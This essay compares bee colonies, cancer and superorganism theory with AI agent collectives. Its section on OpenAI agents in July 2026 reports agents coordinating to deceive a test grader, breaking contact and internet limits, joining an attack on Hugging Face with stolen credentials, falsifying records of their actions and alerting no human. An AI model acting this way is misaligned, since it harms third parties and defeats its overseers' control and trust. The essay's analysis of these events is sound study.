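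In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees north into the range of another subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002) reports that widespread deaths among the northern colonies followed. Cape workers enter a northern colony, develop ovaries while its queen is alive, and lay eggs that the resident workers fail to destroy. The eggs develop into more Cape workers. According to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, these workers do not forage, so the colony dwindles as they multiply. Its queen disappears, the colony dies, and the parasites' offspring move on to other nests.

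All the parasites descend from a single worker. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (2019) reports that her descendants have invaded about 275,000 square kilometres and cause the loss of thousands of colonies a year. It also reports some resistance among the hosts, which respond more strongly when the parasites return.

Relatedness cannot explain why policing fails here. Northern workers are unrelated to the parasites' eggs, so they would gain even more by eating these than by eating their own sisters' eggs. Presumably they cannot tell the parasites' eggs from the queen's. Parasitic Cape workers often produce queen-like chemicals, and their eggs may carry a queen-like mark too. Beekman, Wossler and colleagues report in *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis) are not given differential treatment* that the bees guarding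 the entrance treat the parasites much like other bees.

A similar problem occasionally arises within ordinary European colonies. In rare colonies that researchers call anarchistic, many workers lay eggs despite the queen's presence, and other colonies accept these eggs much more readily than normal worker-laid eggs. After a colony swarms, larvae raised without a queen develop into "rebel" workers with larger ovaries, but in tests in seven colonies, none of their eggs lasted until the next day. The capacity to lay many eggs is therefore not enough, and the defectors that succeed seem to be those whose eggs pass inspection by other workers. Stricter inspection would have a drawback, since workers already destroy some of the queen's eggs by mistake.

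### Cancer as defection

Oldroyd (2002), in *The Cape honeybee*, calls the invading clone a social cancer. Unlike the bees in a hive, the cells in a body normally all descend from one fertilized egg. A cell that never reproduces outside the body loses nothing by helping, since the body's eggs and sperm carry the same genes. This holds only until a cell's genes change. Suppose that normal cells in a tissue exactly replace themselves, while a mutant lineage grows by 10% at each round of division (an invented figure). After 100 rounds, the original mutant cell has about 13,800 descendants and a normal cell has one. The mutant lineage will usually die with the body, but selection among cells favours it until then.

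*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis et al., 2015) describes cancer as the breakdown of five kinds of cooperation between cells. Parasitic Cape honeybee workers break the equivalents of at least three of these in a bee colony.

| Cooperation in a healthy body | What cancer cells do | Cape parasites in a host colony |
|---|---|---|
| Cells limit their division | Divide when the body does not need them to | Lay eggs while a queen is present |
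| Damaged or surplus cells die | Survive when they should die | No clear counterpart |
| Cells do specialized work | Lose or never take up that work | Do not forage |
| Cells share and transport resources | Take more than their share | Raise offspring on food the hosts collect |
| Cells maintain their common surroundings | Break down the matrix and leave waste | No clear counterpart |

Most cancers die with the body they arose in, but the Cape clone moves from colony to colony. This makes it more like the few cancers that spread between animals, such as the facial tumours that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting each other. The cells of such a tumour, like the bees, descend from one individual and have long outlived it.

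The body has checks at several levels. Inside a cell, the protein p53 can halt division or trigger cell death if DNA is damaged. In tissues such as skin and gut, a small number of stem cells do most of the long-term dividing, and the body soon sheds the other cells, along with many mutations. Contact with neighbouring cells and the surrounding matrix also restrains division. Immune cells kill some cells that display abnormal proteins, and this check is the most similar to the policing of eggs in insect colonies.

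Insect workers have no close equivalent to a cell that destroys itself. When a cell dies, almost none of its genes are lost, because nearly every other cell carries them. A worker that lays no eggs gives up sons related to her by 1/2 in favour of brothers related by 1/4, so colonies depend much more on workers policing each other. Bodies can put many of their checks inside individual cells, but a mutation can disable a check in the same cell it was supposed to control. A large share of human cancers, for example, have a damaged gene for p53.

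Sequencing of healthy tissue has since suggested that cells start to defect more often than was thought. In *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (2018), Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues found that clones with mutations in cancer-related genes had taken over much of the normal lining of the oesophagus in middle-aged and older donors. Most such clones never become tumours. In 2021, Bartomeu Colom and colleagues reported that mutant clones in the lining of the mouse oesophagus could even crowd out early tumours. A healthy body therefore seems to resemble a healthy hive, in that members often take the first step towards defection but few get much further. The mouse result also shows that competition between mutant cells can provide some of the suppression that one might attribute to a dedicated mechanism.

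Amdam and Seehuus (2006) propose the honey bee colony as a model for studying how disturbed signals and weak surveillance lead to cancer. The parallel is useful for understanding both colonies and cancer, but it is imperfect because cancer cells arise by mutation from cells with nothing to gain from defecting, while honey bee workers have a reason to defect from the start.

### Three views of what makes a whole

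Biologists and philosophers who accept this evidence still disagree about its importance. Strassmann and Queller describe an organism as a unit in which almost every part seems built for the survival and reproduction of the whole, and few parts gain at the expense of others. A flock of birds is also complex, but its members compete for food and hide from predators behind one another. In 2009 the two biologists proposed defining an organism by high cooperation and very low conflict among its parts. On this view, suppressing defectors is part of what turns a group into an organism.

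Strassmann and Queller do not require an organism to be free of conflict, since even ordinary bodies contain stretches of DNA that copy themselves at the body's expense. They think conflict persists in insect colonies too. In the ant *Formica exsecta*, workers whose queen has mated once kill many of the male larvae and raise more of their sisters. Colonies of *Atta* leafcutter ants have millions of workers but only one queen, and the colony dies when she does. Strassmann and Queller suggest that spare queens would be a simple safeguard but would risk a destructive contest among the queens.

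In *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, Boomsma and Gawne (2018) think that the origin of a superorganism should be identified by Wheeler's original criterion, physically distinct castes for reproduction and for care of the young, rather than by low conflict. They add that the change must be irreversible. Ants, some bees and wasps, and the higher termites met these criteria when they evolved a caste of workers that never mates. Their descendants may become parasites of other colonies, but they do not go back to living alone. Boomsma and Gawne conclude that this step did not require a reduction in conflict, though such a reduction mattered for later elaborations.

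They argue that strict monogamy was necessary instead, much as large bodies evolved from groups that begin as a single fertilized cell. When the queen has one mate, a worker is related to her sisters by 3/4 and to her brothers by 1/4. If she raises equal numbers of each, her average relatedness to them is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring, so even a small advantage in raising siblings is enough to favour helping. Relatedness also supports their view that monogamy came before policing. When the queen has one mate, workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's, so relatedness could not have favoured worker policing until queens began to mate with more males.

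Monogamy limits conflict before any policing exists, so low conflict may have mattered from the beginning after all. But workers in a monogamous colony would still gain by replacing the queen's sons with their own, and they commonly do so in bumblebees and stingless bees, which have castes and often only one mate per queen. A colony can evidently cross Boomsma and Gawne's line while its members still compete to produce males.

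Conflict plays little part in the organizational account. Arnellos and colleagues held conflict constant by comparing genetically uniform groups, and Canciani and colleagues judged the honey bee colony mainly by its signals.

These views differ on stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*. Strassmann and Queller describe how all the larvae develop in brood cells of the same size with the same amount of food, so each female larva can presumably become a queen regardless of what the colony needs. Between 5% and 20% do, although a colony needs a new queen only occasionally, and workers kill the surplus. For Boomsma and Gawne, the colony is fully a superorganism because it has permanent castes. By Queller and Strassmann's standard, the waste makes it less of an organism than a honey bee colony. The organizational account would probably also rank it lower, but for a different reason, which is that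 its workers do not control queen development through food as honey bee workers do.

### A separate requirement or part of regulation?

The *Melipona* case suggests that suppressing defectors may be part of good regulation. Honey bee workers control queen rearing, which also prevents most larvae from becoming queens for their own benefit. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* connects suppression to regulation more directly, since it attributes the suppression to the queen's regulation of secretions from workers' glands. Egg-eating also meets much of Bich and colleagues' test for a regulator. The colony produces the workers that do it, a specific difference between eggs triggers it, and it protects the colony from a disturbance. On this view, a defector is a disturbance from inside, so a separate fourth requirement to suppress defectors would count the same thing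 twice.

But unlike other disturbances, such as a pollen shortage, defectors can evolve to evade whatever controls them. Egg-laying workers leave the most offspring when their eggs closely resemble the queen's, and tumour cells survive when immune cells fail to recognize them. Regulation can even help a defector, because a colony that coordinates its work through a queen's chemicals is vulnerable to any worker that can produce them. Functioning castes and signals do not protect the northern colonies that Cape bees invade.

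Suppression can also exist without regulation. A *Volvox* sphere has little control over its own development, but its cells have little to gain by competing because they all descend from one germ cell. Starting each generation from a single cell prevents many conflicts without any mechanism to detect or respond to them. Because suppression and regulation can each occur without the other, there are good grounds for keeping suppression as a separate requirement, even though a group whose members have different interests will usually need some regulation to meet it.

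Suppression, however, differs in kind from the other three requirements. Mutual dependence, collective constraints and regulation describe how a whole maintains itself now, while suppression determines how long that arrangement can last once some members would gain by breaking it. An animal with a small tumour is still an organism, and a colony is still a unit when the first Cape worker enters. Cooperation among a group's members is therefore not enough to show that the group meets the fourth requirement. It may not have had any defectors yet, and a few weeks without them would be little evidence that it could stop them.

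## The message board of OpenAI's agents, July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to work alone began leaving messages for each other. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the process they broke the limits OpenAI had placed on their contact with each other and with the internet. Nobody designed the group or assigned roles to its members, so we can ask, as we would about an insect colony, how far they had become parts of a whole.

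The most detailed account of how the agents organized themselves is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked.

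The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on impossible tasks had a common interest in getting the grading program to pass them anyway. They thought it would check how they had found their answers, so they worked on deceiving it. It did no such check, so this work could not have raised their scores.

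About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released. In this respect they resembled the cells of a body, which start with the same genes and then take on different work.

### From a call for help to a division of labour

The main board began late on July 8, when an agent named PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most of the early messages were questions and answers about particular tasks. By July 10, most messages were part of large projects in which dozens or hundreds of agents looked for a general way to deceive the grader.

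About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could run for much longer. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and wrote in its reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer became the board's main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. It wrote that it should build a way to delegate instead of owning everything itself.

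Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were busier. These figures are rough because they combine two ways of deciding which messages were assignments. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents sampled at random, 9 had at some point worked on an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but even at 48%, about half the agents would never have worked on one.

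Other roles appeared as the projects grew. Some agents owned a project and were responsible for its progress, some recruited volunteers, and others ran the experiments. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents worked in what they called lanes, which a different set of coordinators assigned. The board's main coordinator sent some orders related to the attack but did not lead it.

### Holds, vetoes and mailboxes

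Agents working on the same files and machines could easily ruin each other's work, so they developed a few shared markers. HOLD meant others should leave something alone for now, STOP and VETO blocked an action or a plan, and "owner" showed which agent was in charge.

One team followed its rules carefully even when they got in the way. Only one member, B, was supposed to write to the team's shared store. A file the team needed disappeared from the store, and B did not respond. Another member, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. D recalled that a third agent had once waited before acting in an emergency, so D announced a countdown to give the others time to object. Nobody objected, so D put the file back. When B returned, it thanked D and agreed to hold its own changes.

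In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The first agent dropped the idea, although both were using a machine without authorization.

The markers also failed fairly often. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another found that someone had changed its team's files despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that another agent was blocking the sender's queue and had ignored requests to pause.

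New conventions spread by copying. On July 9 an agent created a mailbox, a separate place where others could leave messages for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent apparently had the same idea independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. This agent told its peers how to use its mailbox, which had 12 entries by July 11. Another agent then saw a mailbox of this kind and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

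### Risking a run for the others

Some experiments could only work if an agent risked ending its own run. For example, an agent might try something that could crash its workspace, or arrange for information about the grading to reach the board after it had submitted its answer and shut down, when the agent itself could gain nothing from it.

In an early case, one agent urged another to try an action that might crash it permanently. The second agent agreed, announced what it was about to do, and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. Later, the main coordinator assigned long-running agents to recruit volunteers, and the recruiters could be persistent. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in an experiment, writing in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another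 agent told it that its own chance of passing was already gone, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that it was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but would keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did.

Many of the volunteers had little to lose, so this was less of a sacrifice than it looks. They had seen an answer, thought the grader would penalize them for it, and called themselves "poisoned". Hamilton's rule, which weighs the gain to others against the loss to the actor, shows how much this matters. Suppose (with invented figures) that an experiment would raise the chance of passing by one percentage point for each of 300 agents, for an expected gain of 3 passes. A poisoned agent with a 2% chance of passing gives up only 0.02 expected passes, so it should volunteer if it values another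 agent's pass at more than 0.02 ÷ 3, or about 1/150 of its own. For an agent with a 50% chance, the threshold is 0.5 ÷ 3, or 1/6.

The agents' behaviour partly fits this. The agent that first proposed reporting on the grader after submission prepared such an experiment itself, but removed it minutes before submitting. It had judged that its answer would probably pass, that the experiment could make it fail, and that the others would learn little from it. However, one agent with a very large budget left agreed to end its run after others pressed it, although it too thought its own prospects were close to zero.

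Only a few agents refused for ethical reasons. One decided that the activity against Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided actions that could have shut down the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Most agents that noted the attack was outside their task joined it anyway, and none of them alerted a human.

### How far to trust the record

Wijk and colleagues made three two-day visits to OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services for free. The transcripts that OpenAI selected for the first two visits contained about 30% of the relevant activity, but it supplied a much fuller set for the third. When the investigators picked 100 messages at random, they could identify the agent behind 99 of them, and they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

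Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model that most of the agents ran on or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI removed some details and let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, so many of the published passages are paraphrases. OpenAI also set the period they could study. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give the starting date as June 26, but almost all their data come from July 7 or later.

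The biggest weakness of the evidence is that the investigators had to rely on AI to read it. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents under study seem more impressive and coordinated than they were. Instances of the same model had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that their AI assistants misled them on purpose.

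In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the recorded results of some of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but better forgeries would have been harder to find. The board's existence is not in doubt, since the messages themselves survive, but the false records make any single story about an agent's motives less certain than the overall pattern of who wrote to whom.

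### Grinbaum's case for a higher-level entity

The philosopher Grinbaum argues in *The Hermon Moment* (2026) that the agents' use of the message board produced a social order above the agents themselves. He calls this order the Board, as distinct from the place where the messages were stored. In his account, agents create conventions, roles and commitments through many small exchanges, and later agents encounter these as existing rules. He calls this loop self-transcendence. When KAM1196A gave obedience to the collective as a reason for risking its run, a product of the agents' exchanges was influencing one agent's decision.

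He gives four reasons for treating the Board as an entity:

1. It is emergent, because nobody created a higher-level agent of that kind.
2. It is persistent, because its conventions and projects outlast the agents that started them.
3. It is one thing with different parts, such as owners, coordinators and recruiters.
4. It is normatively effective, meaning that agents treat what comes from it as a reason to act.

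The handover from the founder to the coordinator and the spread of mailboxes both support the second feature. The fourth has some support from cases where agents took their concerns to the board instead of to a human. But an agent can obey a message without obeying a collective. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in some settings. An agent that treats requests as instructions would follow a plausible order from a single unknown sender.

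Grinbaum limits the claim, placing the Board at "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". Its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, and it had no single procedure for making decisions. No one could hold it responsible in the way they could a company. He treats the agents' written reasoning as a record of the reasons they gave, which may differ from what caused their behaviour. He also leaves open how representative the exchanges are, since AI systems helped to select them.

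His title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. He expects people to retell the board's gradual growth as if it too had begun with a single founding act, but there is little evidence of one in the record. The first message on the main board was a plea for help, and by then some agents had been using another board for about five hours.

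The claim is convincing within these limits, but modest. Grinbaum compares the Board's autonomy to that of queues and markets, which people create and which then constrain them. A market has all four of his features, but few people would call it alive. Second-order autonomy requires more, because the whole must maintain the conditions that it and its members depend on.

### What the agents made and what OpenAI supplied

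By that standard, the collective was not a second-order autonomous system, even if each agent was autonomous, which is open to doubt. It made some constraints of its own and showed traces of regulation, but its members did not keep each other in existence, and its defences against defectors were almost untested.

Mutual dependence is the criterion the board most clearly fails to meet. Agents did different kinds of work, and some results needed several of them. In one experiment, around a dozen agents offered suggestions, files or corrections to a single volunteer. But an agent that never found the board still ran for as long as its budget allowed. In a filament of *Nostoc*, a cell that cannot fix nitrogen depends on one that can, whereas a recruiter on the board needed volunteers for its project but would have kept running without them.

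The specialization also came partly from outside the collective, because OpenAI had set the agents' budgets. Agents with large budgets tended to become coordinators or owners, and recruiters looked for volunteers among agents whose budgets were running out. In a honey bee colony, by contrast, workers produce the difference between castes through the cells they build and the food they give the larvae.

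The requirement that the group makes its own constraints has much better support. Mailboxes, file-sharing methods and rules about who could write where constrained what agents did, and a convention requires more than one agent. Agents also maintained some of these structures. In one small repair, D replaced the missing file.

The board also helped agents keep their work. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's workspace and memory to an earlier state, but messages on the board remained. Agents began saving copies of their notes there, and one built an automatic log to show the others when a reset had happened. Another agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. The collective had made a structure that supported its members in turn, which is the kind of return that closure requires.

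But this support covered only the agents' notes. The collective did not make the models or the computing power its members ran on, and it could not start new runs. The group grew on July 10 and 11 because OpenAI launched more agents. A bee colony also depends on flowers it did not grow, but its workers turn food from them into new bees. The agents could recruit only from runs that OpenAI had already started, and they could not replace a run that ended.

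The agents also spent most of their effort on deceiving the grader and, from July 11, on the attack, which they hoped would reveal more about how the grading worked. Their upkeep of the mailboxes and backups served those aims. A body also does things besides maintaining itself, but those activities normally help it survive. If the agents had succeeded, they would have passed their tests, but their runs would still have ended.

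### Did the markers regulate anything?

In a honey bee colony, second-order signals such as a larva's diet can vary independently of the process they affect. Most HOLD messages were less independent. An agent posted one because it was about to change something that others were also using, so the message arose from the work it affected. In this respect, these messages were more like ethyl oleate, which foragers use to hold younger bees back from foraging.

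The veto on the email comes closer to a second-order signal. The agent that objected had not made the proposal, and its reasons were unrelated to whether the email would work. The main coordinator is another candidate. Volunteers had tried reporting on the grader on July 9, but interest faded. The coordinator read their reports, made the project a priority again and put other agents in charge of it. It could reconsider which projects mattered without interrupting any of them, and it had got its role through a handover within the group.

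But orders played little part in the biggest change in the agents' behaviour. Early on July 11, an agent posted a working method for getting into Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of agents dropped other work. Of the 533 agents active on the board in that period, over 90% joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader and only 25 as acting on an assignment or division of labour. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they read the same news and wanted the same thing, which would be called self-organization in cells or insects.

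The best example of a response to a specific disturbance came on July 13. Any agent could post on the board under any name. That morning an agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off something nobody wanted. About half an hour later, an agent published a key for signing its messages, which let others check that the messages all came from the same source. Within two and a half hours, 18 more agents did the same, and by the end of the day the group had signed 429 messages.

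Signing meets several of Bich and colleagues' conditions for a regulator. The agents set it up themselves in response to a particular problem, and it changed how they decided which orders to trust. It did not change the content of the orders, so it could vary without disrupting the work. But much of its use came when it was only a few hours old, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The group therefore met the requirement of decoupled regulation only in part, through a handful of episodes, and relied mostly on shared information.

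### The board after a wipe

The July 8 message board followed an earlier one. According to OpenAI's technical report, the earlier board grew out of notes that agents left for each other during training in May. On July 4, heavy use by agents brought down the service that carried it. OpenAI took the service offline the next day and rebuilt it, which erased the messages, although the leaders of the response did not yet understand how significant the board was. Tests resumed on July 7, and the next day agents were again leaving each other messages, using a different method.

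The new board's founder worked out for itself that it could leave messages, and did not know about the other board already in use that day. The new board's appearance therefore only superficially resembles a honey bee colony replacing a lost queen, where the remaining workers provide continuity by detecting the loss of her signals and changing what they do.

The model did carry over. According to OpenAI's report, the agents behind the new board ran on a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier one. A closer parallel is a new colony founded by the same species after the old one has died. The two colonies are similar because they inherited the same genes, and the two boards were probably similar because of what the model had learned. This is a sort of persistence, but it came from OpenAI's training process.

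The events of July 12 are more comparable to queen loss. At about 01:30 a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs. Messages about the attack fell sharply, but the remaining agents kept using the board. By July 13 another agent, the one that introduced signing, had become an important coordinator.

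So the group could lose its leading members and find a new leader. It is less clear whether anything in the group responded to the loss itself. Agents had been taking on coordination all week whenever they saw a use for it, so the recovery may have been only robustness. Honey bee workers respond more specifically to the loss of their queen, by starting to rear a new one. Agents that arrived after July 13 also found the board and began signing, but Wijk and colleagues did not study that period.

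### Cooperation without much policing

The agents had many opportunities to defect. Each had its own task and could have used what others posted while working only for itself, or talked others into doing its work. Wijk and colleagues did not notice free-riding of this kind. Agents preferred work that might help with their own tasks, but they usually shared what they found and rarely traded favours explicitly.

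Policing does not explain this. An agent gave up little by sharing, and a general trick for passing the test would have helped everyone who was stuck. The closest thing to enforcement was the pressure on KAM1196A to keep its promise, which consisted only of argument. Worker bees remove a defector's gain by eating her eggs. Agents that ignored a HOLD drew complaints and sometimes had their changes reversed, but they could continue working. The agent that stayed out of the attack also faced no known penalty.

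Signing could have become a defence against defectors, since it made giving orders in someone else's name harder. However, the impersonation that led to signing was an accident, and any agent could create a key for a new name. A signature showed only that several messages had the same author, not whether that author was working for the group.

The agents' use of shared resources suggests that cooperation alone would not have protected the group for long. The earlier board went down on July 4 because many agents were each making heavy use of the same service, which can happen even when no agent is selfish. The later agents eased the crowding with mailboxes, but mailboxes do not stop an agent from posting too much.

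## Agents trained to cooperate and agents left to mix freely

The agents on the July message board organized themselves without being told to, but OpenAI had already been training its models to work together. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on this, described the training to interviewers in September 2026, and the newsletter Understanding AI collected his remarks. He said the company sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, gives them tools to message one another, and encourages them to reach objectives together.

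Brown called this behaviour very difficult to train. Earlier models had learned to reason alone, and messages from other agents interrupted their reasoning. He also thought that earlier work in the field relied on too much handholding. In 2025 OpenAI still presented multi-agent systems as fixed hierarchies, but its newer agents arrange their work differently from task to task. Brown credited the change mainly to more general and powerful models and did not say what else was different.

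A large collective can also form without joint training or a common task, when many people connect their agents to the same website. The largest collectives of this kind differ from the largest jointly trained ones in so many ways that we cannot attribute every difference to training.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can form a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official version contains four statements, labeled A to D. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down.

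OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents reached a proof. On September 1, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They used an unreleased model to launch agents on all the open prize problems and some easier ones. The agents worked in groups of different sizes and could message each other within their group. Some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

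After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents found a singularity in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). OpenAI's researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents from the other problems to it, added the Euler result to the agents' prompts, and switched them to a version of the model with more training when one became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on those insights.

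The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and received this kind of guidance. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of output. That is around 48,000 tokens per message, so they did a great deal of separate work between messages. If 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent about 270, or three an hour. The July agents communicated less, averaging about 58 messages and files each over five days.

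People chose the problem, the groups, the model and which results to pass between groups, while the agents chose what mathematics to try and what to tell others in their group. OpenAI does not describe roles in the large group, so it is unclear whether coordinators or project owners appeared there, as they had in July.

It is also unclear how much the collective contributed. Brown said he would not attribute "even 10% of the credit" to using many agents, and gave most of it to the model. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents, and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of this run in the "millions of dollars".

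### The status of the proof

The proof covers statements C and D, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. When the result was announced, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* treated the problem as settled, while Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* was more cautious. TechSpot noted that outside mathematicians still had to review the paper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind report, mentions the proof for the forced problem without expressing doubt, but only in passing. The Lean version makes a gap in the logic unlikely, though people still have to confirm that it proves the same statement as the official problem.

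The agents' general approach, which uses an outside force, came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved the forced version of the Euler problem with Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before its release, but it says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

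### Why most posts on Moltbook got no reply

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post and comment on each other's posts, and nobody gives them a common task. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analyses Moltbook's public record from January to March, about 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments. The site had 1.6 million registered agents, but only 174,458 appear in the record.

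No one replied to 93.5% of the posts. The other 6.5% received all the comments, about 20 each on average if these figures cover the same data. The models behind the agents can write and reason fluently, so Lu and colleagues looked for the cause in how the agents were connected.

They treated each post's author and everyone who commented on it within the same hour as a group. They then scored how equal the members of each group were in d, the number of groups a member belongs to across the whole site. The score is 1 − G, where G is the average difference in d between pairs of members, divided by twice the average d.

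If three members each belong to four groups, there are no differences and the score is 1. If one belongs to ten groups and the other two belong to one each, the differences are 9, 9 and 0. Then G = 18 ÷ (3 × 2 × 4) = 0.75, and the score is 0.25. Lu and colleagues computed the average score for Moltbook and four sets of human groups:

| Members | What makes a group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook agents | Taking part in a thread within the same hour | 0.413 |
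| Reddit users | Taking part in a thread | 0.524 |
| Physicists | Writing a paper together | 0.552 |
| Stack Overflow users | Taking part in a question thread | 0.581 |
| Conference attendees | Standing close together | 0.691 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that a few very active agents dominate Moltbook. Many others comment on these agents' posts but don't interact with each other, so what looks like a group discussion is a broadcast. The researchers call this topological collapse. They also looked for coordinated accounts and flagged 66% of the agents, based on signs such as duplicated text and several posts within a few seconds. When they removed these accounts, inequality among the agents remained high and the groups became smaller.

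They argue that such a society has trouble adopting shared norms, because an agent may need to see several members of its group follow a norm before adopting it. In simulations with groups of three, where adoption required a majority of the other members, a norm that began with 5% of agents fell to 1.6%, while one that began with 15% reached 96.6%. They estimate that a norm on Moltbook would have to start with more than 30% of agents to spread.

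### Are hubs the cause?

The lack of replies is well documented, but the evidence that hubs cause it is much weaker. The simulations compared pairs with groups of three and five, but included no groups built around a hub. Pairs spread the norm best from a small start, reaching about 91% from the same 5%, because the rules let a single contact pass it on.

Lu and colleagues also ran discussions with 22 models and found that the equality score barely changed from one model to another, because the researchers decided which agents would be in each group and the score depends only on group membership. The agents' behaviour, however, varied widely with the model. Under identical conditions, almost no agents running on one model adopted the proposed norm, while nearly all did on two others.

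The score is also a poor measure of conversation. A long exchange between one very active agent and two newcomers would score low, while three agents that each left one unrelated remark in the same thread, and nowhere else, would score 1. The largest gap in the table, 0.28, is between Moltbook and the conference, where people met in person. The gap between Moltbook and Reddit, the human case most similar to it, is only 0.11.

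Lu and colleagues acknowledge that because they studied only one platform, they cannot separate the effects of the agents from those of Moltbook's feed, notifications and thread ranking. They measured the spread of norms rather than success at solving problems. A simpler explanation is that the agents had little reason to reply, because another agent's post rarely helped them do anything. That would fit the evidence from groups that do have a common task.

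### What happens when researchers vary the organization

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents 12 automatically scored tasks, from speeding up computer code to formal mathematics. In the main comparison, all the agents ran on the same 27-billion-parameter model and worked for 12 hours. Some worked alone, and others worked in teams that shared a forum and had no roles or manager. A team's score was the best result from any member.

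On eight of the tasks, a team of ten did better on average than the best of ten agents working alone. Since the team and the solo agents were equal in number and worked for the same time, the difference must come from what the teammates shared. They mostly reported what they had tried and how it had scored. Some habits also spread without anyone assigning them. On one task, after one agent began announcing its experiments in advance, 88% of its teammates did too.

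Teams of 100 agents scored lower on average than teams of 64 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tested both sizes. Ten separate teams of ten also beat one team of 100 on each of those tasks, by 8% to 30%. The researchers think copying explains much of this. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes after it appeared. Such copying helps a small team but can lead a large one to settle on a single approach too early. The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs for each size. The forum's index also showed these teams only new and unread posts, which may have made earlier findings harder to locate.

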